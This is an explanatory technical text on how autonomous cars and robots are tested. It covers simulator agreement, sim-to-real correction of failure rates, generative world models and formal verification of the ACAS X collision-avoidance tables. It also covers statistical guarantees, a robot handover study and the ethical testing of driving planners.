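SimFusion trains a program to predict whether a simple simulator and a detailed one will agree on a scenario, and uses the simple one only when agreement is likely. On average, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching with the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. But it also missed some failures. When the researchers repeated a sample of emergency-braking tests in the detailed simulator after they had passed in the simple one, 20% failed.

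Detailed simulators can also give different results for the same scenario. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) replayed critical scenarios between two simulators used in industry, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and found that the safety verdicts often differed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore recommends repeating any failure in a second simulator. This removes some false alarms, but two simulators can share the same mistake. For example, if neither models low sun, a car that cannot see in low sun will still pass its tests in both.

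### Traffic that matches human drivers

The Michigan traffic model produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the recorded 3.00. Liu and colleagues also compared its mix of crash types and road layouts with records from the city of Ann Arbor and found a close match, which makes it less likely that the total is right only because errors cancel out. They had no real data to check traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

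Even a perfect match with records of human traffic would only show that the model is realistic when people drive among other people. An automated car may behave in ways that human drivers rarely do, such as braking in the middle of an intersection for no good reason. Whether a crash follows depends on how the driver behind responds, and records of human traffic contain few examples of such responses.

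Suppose that human drivers brake like this once in 100,000 miles, and that the car behind hits them 0.1% of the time. If the model uses 1% by mistake, it adds 0.09 crashes per million miles to a human total of 3, which is hard to notice. But if an automated car brakes like this once in 100 miles, the same mistake raises its estimated rate from 10 crashes per million miles to 100.

A robot simulator tuned on familiar control programs may likewise misrank a new program that gets into situations the others did not (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026).

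### Correcting simulations with a few real trials

A few real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. In the simplest method, engineers run n scenarios both in the simulator and in reality. They then add the average difference to the result of a much larger set of N simulated runs:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ s<sub>j</sub> + (1/n) Σ (r<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>)

Each simulated result s and real result r is scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot fails in 10% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it fails 12 times in reality and 9 times in simulation, so r − s averages 0.03 and the corrected failure rate is 13%. If the robot fails both in reality and in simulation in eight of those trials, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the 100 real trials alone. Matching that precision without a simulator would take about twice as many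 real trials.

The method requires the paired scenarios to be a random sample of the larger set, and the simulator to fail in mostly the same scenarios as the robot. If none of the failures in the example coincided, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and the engineers would get a better estimate without the simulator. The method also does little to correct estimates of rare crash rates. If 100 paired drives produce no crash in either setting, the correction is zero, however wrong the simulated crash rate is.

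Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose a method that needs no matched pairs. Before each real trial, a program uses a bank of simulators to predict whether the result will be above or below the current estimate, τ, and places an imaginary bet of size

b = λ |m − τ| / v, up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the simulators' combined prediction of the average result, v is their combined variance, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. After the trial, the program gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the result well. It then updates the estimate, which is an average of the real results weighted by the bets:

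τ = Σ b<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub> / Σ b<sub>i</sub>

Only real results enter this average, but the simulators still influence it. The bets shrink as τ approaches m, so later trials hardly move the estimate once it is close to the simulators' prediction. This reduces random error if the prediction is good but introduces bias if it is not. Mahboob and colleagues prove that the method is more accurate than a plain average exactly when it reduces variance by more than the square of the bias.

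The researchers assume that the trials are independent. The ideal bet size also depends on the true average, which the engineers are trying to find, and the researchers have not proved how close the practical version comes to the ideal. They offer a check on whether the simulators are helping, based on the program's imaginary winnings, which start at 1. If the simulators have no predictive advantage, the chance of finishing with 20 or more is at most 5%.

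The researchers tried the method on a robot arm that had to move a bucket about 10 centimetres, and measured how far from the target it ended up. They used the average of 119 real trials as the reference and tested the method on sets of 30 consecutive trials. The "simulators" were collections of probability distributions, with no model of the arm. With most collections, the method gave smaller errors than a plain average, especially in later trials, but a deliberately biased collection did not help.

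The study shows these gains in charts but does not include the number of real trials saved. The sets of 30 also overlap heavily and come from the same 119 trials as the reference, so they amount to one small experiment.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

In a conventional simulator, programmers write the rules for traffic and build the scenery, while a generative simulator learns from recordings. Some generative models produce the paths of vehicles and pedestrians on a map. Others, usually called world models, take the latest camera images and the robot's next action and generate video of what happens next. A simulator can also combine conventional and generative parts. In DriveArena, an ordinary traffic program moves the vehicles, a generative model turns the scene into camera images, and the driving software responds to those images.

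Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found no standard way to judge the quality of generated scenarios. For robots, researchers can compare generated results with real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six robot control programs in the same 90 sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations. For each evaluation, a world model received the first camera image and the robot's actions and generated a video of what followed. GPT-5 judged from the video whether the robot had completed its task. The success rates from the generated videos correlated with the real ones at 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

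This shows that the model could compare these six programs, but not that its success rates were correct. A model that added 10 percentage points to every real rate would still have a correlation of 1 with the real rates. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations with real trials, but the simulated scores were slightly too high.

One reason may be that world models sometimes show a robot completing a task after it has failed to grasp the object. *DreamTrue* (2026) found this in earlier models. Based on the trend in their results, those models would report a true success rate of 10% as about 18%. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 13 percentage points to 7, although this was measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

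### Adding recorded crashes

Models trained on ordinary driving have very few examples of crashes to learn from. A program can force a crash by steering another car into the vehicle under test, but the result may look nothing like a real crash. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, present CrashSim, which uses recorded crashes to guide the scenarios it generates.

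CrashSim starts from a recorded scene of ordinary city driving. A vision-language model identifies road users who could come into conflict, using US statistics on types of crash. CrashSim then finds a similar case in a small library of reconstructed crashes. The timing and relative movement of those vehicles guide a diffusion model, which generates the new scenario.

In the last four seconds before real crashes, drivers tended to brake harder and harder. CrashSim reproduced this braking, but in two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, the other car mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test. A system that fails only when another car accelerates towards it in this way may have no fault worth fixing.

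CrashSim also came closest to the real mix of crash types, partly because the same kind of statistics guided the generation. The researchers used it to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. As with other deliberately dangerous tests, the share of these scenarios that a driving system fails is not its crash rate on real roads. The recorded crashes come from human driving, so the set may lack the kinds of crash that only automated cars cause.

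### Which generated runs count as tests

An engineer may ask a generative simulator for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and get daytime traffic with no pedestrian. *WM-Cov* describes a way to check each run before adding it to the coverage total. The check rejects runs that lack the requested conditions, and runs whose outcome comes from a simulator fault, such as an emergency stop where two parts of the map do not join. Repeats of the same failure count once towards the variety of failures found. The remaining runs count as valid, including the safe ones. Valid coverage is the share of requested cells that contain at least one valid run.

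The researchers applied these rules to 1,219 apparently dangerous events from TeraSim, the platform behind the Michigan traffic simulation. They classed 230 as valid failures of the driving system and 299 as valid dangerous situations. The other 690, or 57%, were artefacts of the simulation.

Choosing 100 of these events for coverage alone gave 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. WM-Cov's selection rule gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with only slightly lower coverage. The rule penalises events with high artefact scores, so this result depends on the scores being right. When the researchers reviewed 141 labels, the artefact labels held up, but only 41% of all labels matched exactly, mainly because of disagreements over what counts as a duplicate.

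The researchers also requested 360 runs from DriveArena, and 304 ran in full. Of the five-second runs, 97% finished, compared with 72% of the runs lasting seven and a half seconds, so counting requested runs would overstate the amount of testing most for the longer runs. The researchers did not repeat any of the runs with a real car, so even the valid runs show only what could plausibly happen.

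## How testing compares with formal proof

A simulator calculates one run at a time, so some runs always remain untested, however accurate it is. Formal verification covers every possible case at once, but only for a system that has been described mathematically. Its three main methods are model checking, theorem proving and reachability analysis.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot moves along a corridor towards a person standing still. Once a second, it measures its distance d from the person. If d is more than 3 metres, it moves forward 1 or 2 metres. Otherwise it stays where it is. It starts 10 metres away and must never reach the person.

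A *model checker* starts at 10 metres and lists every distance the robot can reach, from 10 down to 2. There are 34 possible routes but only nine distances, and the program needs to examine each distance only once because the robot's next move depends only on its current distance. None of the nine is zero, so the robot is safe. If the robot could also move 4 metres at once, the program would find the route 10, 8, 4, 0 and print it as a counterexample. The difficulty is the number of states, since a model with ten quantities of nine values each has 9<sup>10</sup> states, or about 3.5 billion.

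In *theorem proving*, a person derives the result from the rules, usually with a program that checks every step. The robot can now start at any distance d above 1 metre and move forward up to 2 metres each second. If d is more than 3 before a move, it is more than 1 afterwards. If d is 3 or less, the robot stays put. So a robot that starts more than 1 metre away is still more than 1 metre away after one second, and therefore after any number of seconds. This proof covers infinitely many distances, which no program could list one by one. The same argument shows that a robot that stops at T metres and moves at most s metres at a time stays more than T − s metres away if it starts more than T − s metres away, so it is safe whenever T is at least s.

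*Reachability analysis* calculates the set of all states the system could be in at each moment. If the robot starts between 9 and 10 metres away, it is between 7 and 10 metres away after one second, between 5 and 10 after two, and between 3 and 10 after three. After four seconds the set contains every distance above 1 metre and up to 10 metres, and it never grows again. For cars and aircraft the exact set is usually too complicated to calculate, so programs enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box. If the box contains no collision, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the alarm may be false, because the collision may lie in the part of the box outside the exact set.

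### What "exhaustive" means

All three methods cover every behaviour the model allows under its stated assumptions. In the corridor, the assumptions are that the sensor is accurate, the robot stops at once and the person stands still. If the real sensor can overstate the distance by 1.5 metres, a robot that is 2 metres away may read 3.5 metres, move forward 2 metres and hit the person. The proof is still correct for the model, but it does not apply to a robot with this sensor.

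A test on the real robot includes its actual sensor, brakes and floor, whether or not anyone thought to describe them, but it shows only how the robot behaved in that one run.

Charisi and colleagues claim that testing can cover more scenarios than proof. It can cover more kinds of scenario, but not a larger number. The corridor proof covers infinitely many scenarios, which no set of tests can do, but none of them includes a wet floor, a faulty sensor or a person who steps forward.

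### Estimating the risk of a mid-air collision

Researchers have applied both testing and formal proof to aircraft collision avoidance. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that detects approaching aircraft and gives the pilot *advisories*, which are instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. TCAS chooses advisories using rules that engineers wrote by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it. ACAS X looks up the situation in a table of scores that a computer calculated in advance, and gives the advisory with the best score.

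Testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these ends in a collision. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) point out that even near mid-air collisions are too rare to measure accurately from recorded flights. Testers therefore generate encounters from a statistical model of air traffic.

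Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, used such a model, built from nine months of US radar data, to simulate millions of encounters. They ran both systems in the same ones and calculated

risk ratio = P(near-collision with the system) ÷ P(near-collision without it)

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
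| Near-collisions the system caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Total risk ratio, as published | 3.60% | 1.48% |

For every 10,000 near-collisions that would occur without a collision avoidance system, 360 would occur with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X. ACAS X would fail to prevent 67 of those 148 and would cause the other 81, for example by telling a pilot to level off into the other aircraft's path.

Holland and colleagues adjusted ACAS X through nine versions over fifteen months and assessed each one in simulation, so part of its lead may come from being tuned to the simulation models. The estimate also depends on how the simulated pilots respond. A simulation in which pilots always obey the system would not produce the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, which happened after one crew followed air traffic control instead of a conflicting TCAS advisory.

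### Working out where an advisory is safe

The ACAS X table is too complicated to verify directly. It defines more than 29 million regions between its entries, which would give at least half a trillion cases to consider, according to Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, instead worked out where each advisory is safe without looking at the table, then compared the results with the table's choices.

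The model has two aircraft, and only one of them reacts. Seen from above, both fly in straight lines, and the non-reacting aircraft also keeps a constant vertical speed. The pilot of the reacting aircraft begins to comply within a set time and accelerates by at least a quarter of gravity. The model also assumes that the system has exact values for every position and speed.

Suppose an aircraft is flying level when its pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The slowest permitted response is to accelerate upwards at about 8 feet per second squared for about 3 seconds and then climb steadily. From then on, the height gained after t seconds is

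h = vt − v²/(2a)

where v is the climb rate and a the acceleration. This comes to 25t − 39 feet, so the aircraft is 100 feet above its old height after about 5.6 seconds. If another aircraft is approaching at the old height at 800 feet per second, it has to be at least 500 + 5.6 × 800, or about 5,000 feet, away when the climb begins. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the distance rises to about 9,000 feet. Every other permitted response takes the aircraft higher, so this one path settles infinitely many.

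The same reasoning gives a *safe region* for each advisory. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof, presents the theorem in roughly this form:

(start ∧ L) → [(advisory; acceleration; motion)*] no near-collision

L means that the other aircraft is in the safe region for the current advisory. The star allows the steps in round brackets to repeat any number of times, and any new advisory must also satisfy L. The square brackets mean that the result holds for every possible outcome of those steps. The program KeYmaera checked the proof.

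### Checking 648 billion states

The table stores scores for 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 previous advisories, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles. These combine into 648,591,384,375 states, and the researchers checked the advisory in every one.

Assuming a three-second pilot delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the states. In these, the table's advisory was outside its safe region although another advisory would have been inside. The other 97.7% include states in which no advisory met the condition, so they can't all be counted as safe. Because some of the states hardly ever occur in flight, 2.3% is also not the rate at which the table would fail in use.

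In one counterexample, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away horizontally, is descending at the same rate and closing at 180 feet per second. If neither pilot reacts, the two cross in altitude before they meet and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The first aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and 22 seconds after the start the other passes only 67 feet below it. The researchers and the ACAS X team traced this mainly to a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

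Many of the other counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second and often corrected itself in time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves a second theorem, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent a near-collision. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about pilots. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

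In one of the remaining cases, the aircraft with ACAS X is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the other, 300 feet above it, is descending at 3,000. They are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and closing slowly. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to comply and two more to respond to a second advisory, none of the available advisories is certain to keep the aircraft apart. An initial advisory of "Do not descend" would have left a safe option.

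It is less clear what the formal analysis found that simulation had missed. The 2016 study includes another "do not climb" case much like the one above, and reports that the ACAS X team had found that behaviour independently by simulation. The clearer gain was completeness. Simulated encounters follow the frequencies in radar data, so they seldom reach unusual states, whereas the exhaustive check reached them as easily as any others. In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs at 10,000 feet per minute towards another that is seven seconds away, and ACAS X gives no advisory. The developers also received billions of specific cases to turn into stress tests, and a proof covering the states in which the advice was safe.

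But the proof does not cover all of ACAS X. The theorem covers every position within a safe region, but the researchers compared it with the table only at the table's stored points. They call this comparison "a (thorough) test of the ACAS X logic tables, but not a verification".

The gaps between the points matter because ACAS X blends the scores from neighbouring points. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and then 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5 and "level off" still scores 6, so ACAS X chooses "level off", which is the best choice at neither point. If levelling off is dangerous there, checking only the two points won't reveal it. Apollo had the same kind of problem when it crashed at 90 metres but ran safely at 85 and 95.

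### When the other pilot also reacts

In the first proofs, the other aircraft flies in a straight line, but real pilots turn and climb, sometimes in the wrong direction. Cleaveland and colleagues modelled the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make any manoeuvre within set limits. They proved that if the first aircraft starts in a suitable region, its pilot always has a response that avoids a near-collision.

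The region must be smaller than before, because the other aircraft could be in more places. If that aircraft can accelerate vertically at 2 feet per second squared, it can be 100 feet above or below its expected height after ten seconds. The theorem also requires the first aircraft to be able to outmanoeuvre the second, since otherwise no strategy is certain to work. Relaxing each assumption brings the model closer to real flying, but the proof gets harder and covers fewer starting positions.

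### Learned components

To save memory, researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the ACAS X tables. According to Katz and colleagues, these were among the first neural networks that anyone tried to verify formally. A typical property to verify is that the network always advises the pilot to climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below.

A tiny network shows how such a proof works and why it gets expensive. It has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and calculates

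y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The output y never exceeds 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6. A simple verifier calculates the range of each part separately. The first part lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so this method proves only that y is at most 1. The bound is loose because the calculation doesn't account for both parts depending on the same x. Splitting the input range into ten equal pieces and calculating a bound for each lowers the overall bound to 0.6, which proves the property. With five inputs, splitting each range into ten would produce 100,000 combinations to check, and a camera image has far more than five inputs. Practical verifiers split the ranges more efficiently, but large networks are still difficult to verify.

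Engineers can prove that small changes to a particular photograph will not change a perception network's output, but the requirement they care about is that the network detects every pedestrian. They can't state that requirement precisely enough to prove it, because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

For networks that choose actions, engineers can instead leave the network unproved and formally verify a check on its output. Jeannin and colleagues suggest comparing each advisory with its safe region during flight and replacing an unsafe advisory if another would be safe. The check works the same way whether the advisory comes from a table or a network, because it depends only on the advisory and the positions and speeds of the aircraft. But if the sensors report the wrong positions, the check can give the wrong result.

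### Statistical guarantees

A statistical guarantee lies between a proof and a set of individual tests. It applies to the whole range of scenarios, but it allows for exceptions. If engineers draw n independent scenarios from a fixed distribution, the measured failure rate will be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence requires 18,445 random samples. The formula does not depend on how the system works or how many factors vary, so it applies equally to a thermostat and a neural network with a billion parameters. The Michigan competency test also aims for 95% confidence, but unlike random sampling, it relies on an assumption about how the car behaves between tested cases.

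Checking a random sample of 18,445 states from the ACAS X table would have estimated the 2.3% counterexample rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, with one 35-millionth of the work. But the engineers would have found about 430 counterexamples instead of 15.2 billion, and would have had no assurance about any particular state they had not sampled.

The guarantee, like the crash-rate estimates described earlier, holds only for the distribution that produced the scenarios. An error of one percentage point is also far too large for crash rates, so estimating rare failures still requires much larger samples or importance sampling.

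In *probabilistic model checking*, engineers give each transition in a model a probability, and a program calculates the exact probability of an outcome over all possible runs. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) did this for ACAS X. But Jeannin and colleagues note that this analysis uses the same kind of simplified model that the designers used to calculate the table, so it shares many of the design's assumptions. An error in those assumptions would affect both the system and the check.

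### Three methods and one handover

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, applied probabilistic model checking, simulation and physical trials to the same task, the handover by BERT2, the robot in the coverage studies described earlier. They wanted to know how often the handover succeeds when the person knows the procedure and is trying to follow it. They required a success rate of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

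| Method, in the order used | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Model checking, with guessed sensor errors | 99.9995% |
| Simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Trials with ten people, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Simulation after tuning, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Model checking after tuning | 88.0% |

The first discrepancy between the model checker and the simulator was that the robot dropped the object in 20 of the 100 simulated runs, while the model did not allow for drops. Before recruiting volunteers, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. The model should therefore have included drops, but the simulated drop rate was much too high.

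The trials then revealed failures that neither had predicted. In two of the 12 failed handovers, the object was dropped. In seven, the pressure sensor did not register the person's pull, because some people pulled more gently than the researchers had expected. In three, the tracking system lost the object and gave the wrong location for it.

The researchers adjusted the simulator to match. They gave the object and the robot's joints more realistic physical properties, lowered the simulated person's minimum pulling force from 5 newtons to 1, and made the tracking fail at about the observed rate.

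Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model hardly changed its result, which stayed above 99.999%. The model let the robot take many readings, each with its own independent chance of error. If a sensor misses 7% of the time, five independent readings all miss about twice in a million attempts. But a person who pulls gently tends to go on pulling gently, so in the trials the errors lasted for the whole handover. When the researchers allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects and a rare software crash gave

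0.9286 × 0.9694 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The factors are the chances that the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the motion-planning software work.

The final agreement is less impressive because the researchers had tuned both the simulator and the model to the trials. The ± 0.1% in their average of 87.9% ± 0.1% describes only how closely the three methods agree. With 88 successes in 100 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 94%, or somewhat outside that range if people differ in how well they do. One volunteer succeeded only six times out of ten. The result is still enough to conclude that the robot probably falls short of the factory requirement.

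The disagreements were more useful than the agreement because each one led the researchers to a specific mistake. The tuned simulation also exposed a new fault in one of its 500 runs, when the control code crashed because it could not handle a timeout in the motion planner. If the real robot has the same fault at the same rate, 100 trials had an 82% chance of missing it.

The results for the other requirements show that a perfect score can mislead. The model checker calculated a probability of 1 that the robot never hands over the object when the person is not ready. But the person in the model was always ready, and the researchers had assumed that the sensors would never wrongly report readiness. They had no evidence for that assumption, because every volunteer had been ready in every trial. The model therefore hardly included the situation that the requirement covers, so the proof gives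 little assurance, much like a test whose monitor never triggers.

In the tuned simulation, the robot released the object in all 446 runs where the person was ready, compared with 88 of 98 trials. In the monitor, "ready" meant three correct sensor readings, so it could not detect a sensor error. The model contained no speeds or distances, so the researchers could not use it to check whether the robot started slowly enough. The robot started too fast in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulated runs.

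### What cheaper proofs can and cannot supply

Proofs used to need so much expert work that engineers reserved them for small, critical parts. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and describes a method that automatically derives an explicit safe region from an aircraft's path.

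Language models can reduce the work of proving properties of software, because they can write the proof while a separate program checks every step. Suppose a model proves that a software library never crashes from a memory error, provided the library runs as a single thread and its input stays below a set size. The proof then covers every input within those limits, which no amount of testing could do.

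Code suits this kind of proof because the definition of a programming language fixes exactly what each instruction does, and "memory error" has a precise meaning. No comparably exact rules determine when a pedestrian steps off the kerb or how far a lorry driver looks before turning.

Suppose engineers prove that a car's software always commands full braking at least 20 metres before an obstacle. At 60 km/h on a dry road, a car that brakes at three quarters of gravity stops in about 19 metres. On a wet road with half the grip, it needs about 38 metres. The proof holds on both roads, but the car stops in time only on the dry one. The engineers could add friction to the model and prove that the car stops in time whenever grip is above some minimum, but they would still have to measure real roads to find out how often grip falls below that. The proof would also apply only to obstacles that the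 sensors had already detected.

A language model can write a model of a street as easily as it writes a proof. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the street model, but not that the street model is accurate. We need recordings, trials or experience on the road to find out whether people behave as it assumes.

If proofs took less effort, they would still help developers remove many faults that testers now find by luck. In the handover study, trying to prove that the control code handles every possible error would probably have exposed the planner crash, which appeared once in 500 simulated runs. It would not have revealed that some people pull too gently, because the code doesn't determine how hard people pull.

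## Testing ethical behaviour in automated driving

In the handover study, everyone could agree that the robot should give the object to a person who was ready for it. It is harder to agree on what an automated car should do when it catches up with a cyclist on a narrow road and another car is coming the other way. Moving over to overtake gives the cyclist more room but brings the two cars closer together. Waiting behind the cyclist is safer for everyone but delays the passengers. A simulator can run this scenario thousands of times and record every distance, but people still have to decide which distances are acceptable.

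Engineers can generate scenarios for ethical requirements much as they do for other requirements, but the test oracle is harder to define. Zhou and colleagues found that methods for generating driving scenarios seldom take ethical factors into account. The researchers offer a checklist covering issues such as bias, privacy and compliance with standards. It can help people design scenarios, but it is not a means of judging what the car does in them.

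### Three forms of ethical requirement

Charisi and colleagues suggest three ways to write down an ethical requirement. Regulators, designers and users might each contribute to it.

The first is a set of formal or legal rules, such as "never drive onto the pavement to avoid damage to the car". A monitor like those in the handover study can check such a rule automatically, and some robots also reason from explicit rules while operating. But rules can conflict or not cover a given case.

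The second is a set of example cases with approved answers. People might agree that the car should wait behind the cyclist if the oncoming car is 3 seconds away and may overtake if it is 15 seconds away. The oracle is clear for those two cases, but someone has to decide what the examples imply at 8 seconds.

The third is a "statistical envelope" around a large, possibly random, set of test cases. Engineers run the system on every case and require the overall pattern of results to stay within set limits. Charisi and colleagues give no example.

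### An invented envelope for risk

The limits and figures in this example are made up. A tester draws a million runs at random from a model of city traffic and scores every injury from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst possible). The envelope requires that no group of road users suffers more than twice as much total harm as any other.

| Software version | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Passengers | Highest ÷ lowest |
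|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 20 | 2 |

Version A fails. Version B passes only because it injures more passengers, and nobody is better off. The tester therefore adds a second limit, that no group's total may exceed 50, and only version C meets both limits.

The result also depends on which runs the tester counts. Suppose that passengers are present in every run, pedestrians in half of them and cyclists in a tenth. Version C then scores 80 for pedestrians, 300 for cyclists and 20 for passengers per million runs in which the group is present. By this count, cyclists bear 15 times as much harm as passengers, and version C fails. More runs would reduce the sampling error in these figures but would not show which way of counting is fairer.

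An envelope is also a weak check on any single run. If the car needlessly drove into one pedestrian, that would add at most 1 to a total of 40, so engineers would still need some rules that apply to every run.

### Planners that share out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a test of this general kind. For each of many possible paths for the car, their planner estimates every road user's risk R, the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm H. Harm depends on factors such as mass, speed, angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender.

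The planner then scores each path partly on three quantities, where lower is better:

- average risk: (1/n) Σ R<sub>i</sub>
- inequality: the average of |R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>| over all pairs of road users
- worst harm: (max H<sub>i</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>, where γ is a constant of at least 1

Suppose one path gives a passenger, a cyclist and a pedestrian risks of 1, 2 and 9, and another gives each of them a risk of 5. The first path has a lower average risk, 4 compared with 5, but its inequality is 5.3, while the second path's is zero. If the planner adds average risk and inequality with equal weight, it picks the second path, even though the total risk is a quarter higher. The worst-harm term ignores probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible crash counts as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance. A fourth term gives less weight to the risk of people responsible for the danger,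 for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The researchers ran the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They also ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group, because most of the others were close to zero with all three planners. The ethical planner gave other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, much lower risks than the selfish one did, and raised the car's own risk by a smaller amount.

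In the accidents that occurred in simulation, however, the harm to other road users was similar with both planners. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. An envelope based on predicted risk could therefore show an improvement that one based on injuries would not. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did.

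In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's own point of view. A driver with the car in their blind spot is less able to predict what it will do next, so the same manoeuvre may be riskier from that driver's point of view. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planners, which minimise the risk from the car's point of view, the risk from the other road users' point of view, and the average of the two. When turning left at a T-junction, for example, the first planner went ahead of an approaching vehicle and the other two waited.

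Over 683 scenarios, the averaging planner exposed the car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the self-centred planner did, and each of the other road users to 8.4% to 22.3% less. The planner that considered only the other road users did worst overall. Compared with the averaging planner, it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making the others much safer.

These percentages are reductions in the same kind of risk that the planners were built to minimise, not reductions in injuries. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the car.

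### Changing one feature at a time

*Metamorphic testing* checks a system without needing to know the correct answer for each test. The tester runs a scenario, changes one feature, runs it again and compares the two results. For example, a program that measures the shortest footpath between two towns should give the same length in both directions, and a tester can check this without knowing the length.

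The rule that links the two results is called a metamorphic relation. One relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) is that the car should slow down if day becomes night. Another is that a car steering to avoid an obstacle should steer the same way when the tester adds more road users. The second relation is wrong if an added road user is standing in the car's new path, so relations need checking too. In *AutoMT* (2025), which derives relations from traffic rules, three experts rated whether each relation matched its rule.

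### The adult, the child and the boar

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply this method to crashes that the car cannot avoid. They looked for principles that most people would accept, drawing on German government guidelines, two theories of human values and the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. They turned four principles into relations:

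| Principle | What the test checks |
|---|---|
| Treat individuals equally | The car drives identically if only a feature such as age, gender or skin tone changes |
| Protect people before animals | The car is less likely to hit a person than a pet |
| Minimise casualties | If one lane contains fewer people, casualties do not exceed that smaller number |
| Consider traffic rules | The car is more likely to hit people who are breaking the rules than people who are following them |

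The researchers write the first relation as

r(s<sub>i</sub>) = r(s<sub>j</sub>) ∧ p(s<sub>i</sub>) ≠ p(s<sub>j</sub>) → π(s<sub>i</sub>) = π(s<sub>j</sub>)

Here r is everything about a scenario that may affect the decision, p is the protected features, and π is how the car drives. Testers can use this relation without deciding who should be hit. It may be too strict, because a car would fail if it gave a child more room than an adult, as a careful driver does.

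The other three relations state directly whom the car should favour, so they are only as good as the principles behind them. For the fourth, the researchers cite a survey in which a girl is crossing on red straight ahead of the car and an elderly woman is crossing on green in the next lane. 86% of people chose to go straight and hit the girl. But going straight also requires no action, so the answers may partly reflect a reluctance to swerve.

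The relations can also conflict. If two people are crossing illegally in one lane and one person is crossing legally in the other, the third relation favours the two and the fourth favours the one. The researchers keep everything else equal when they compare numbers of people, so the conflict doesn't arise in their tests, but it can still occur on the road.

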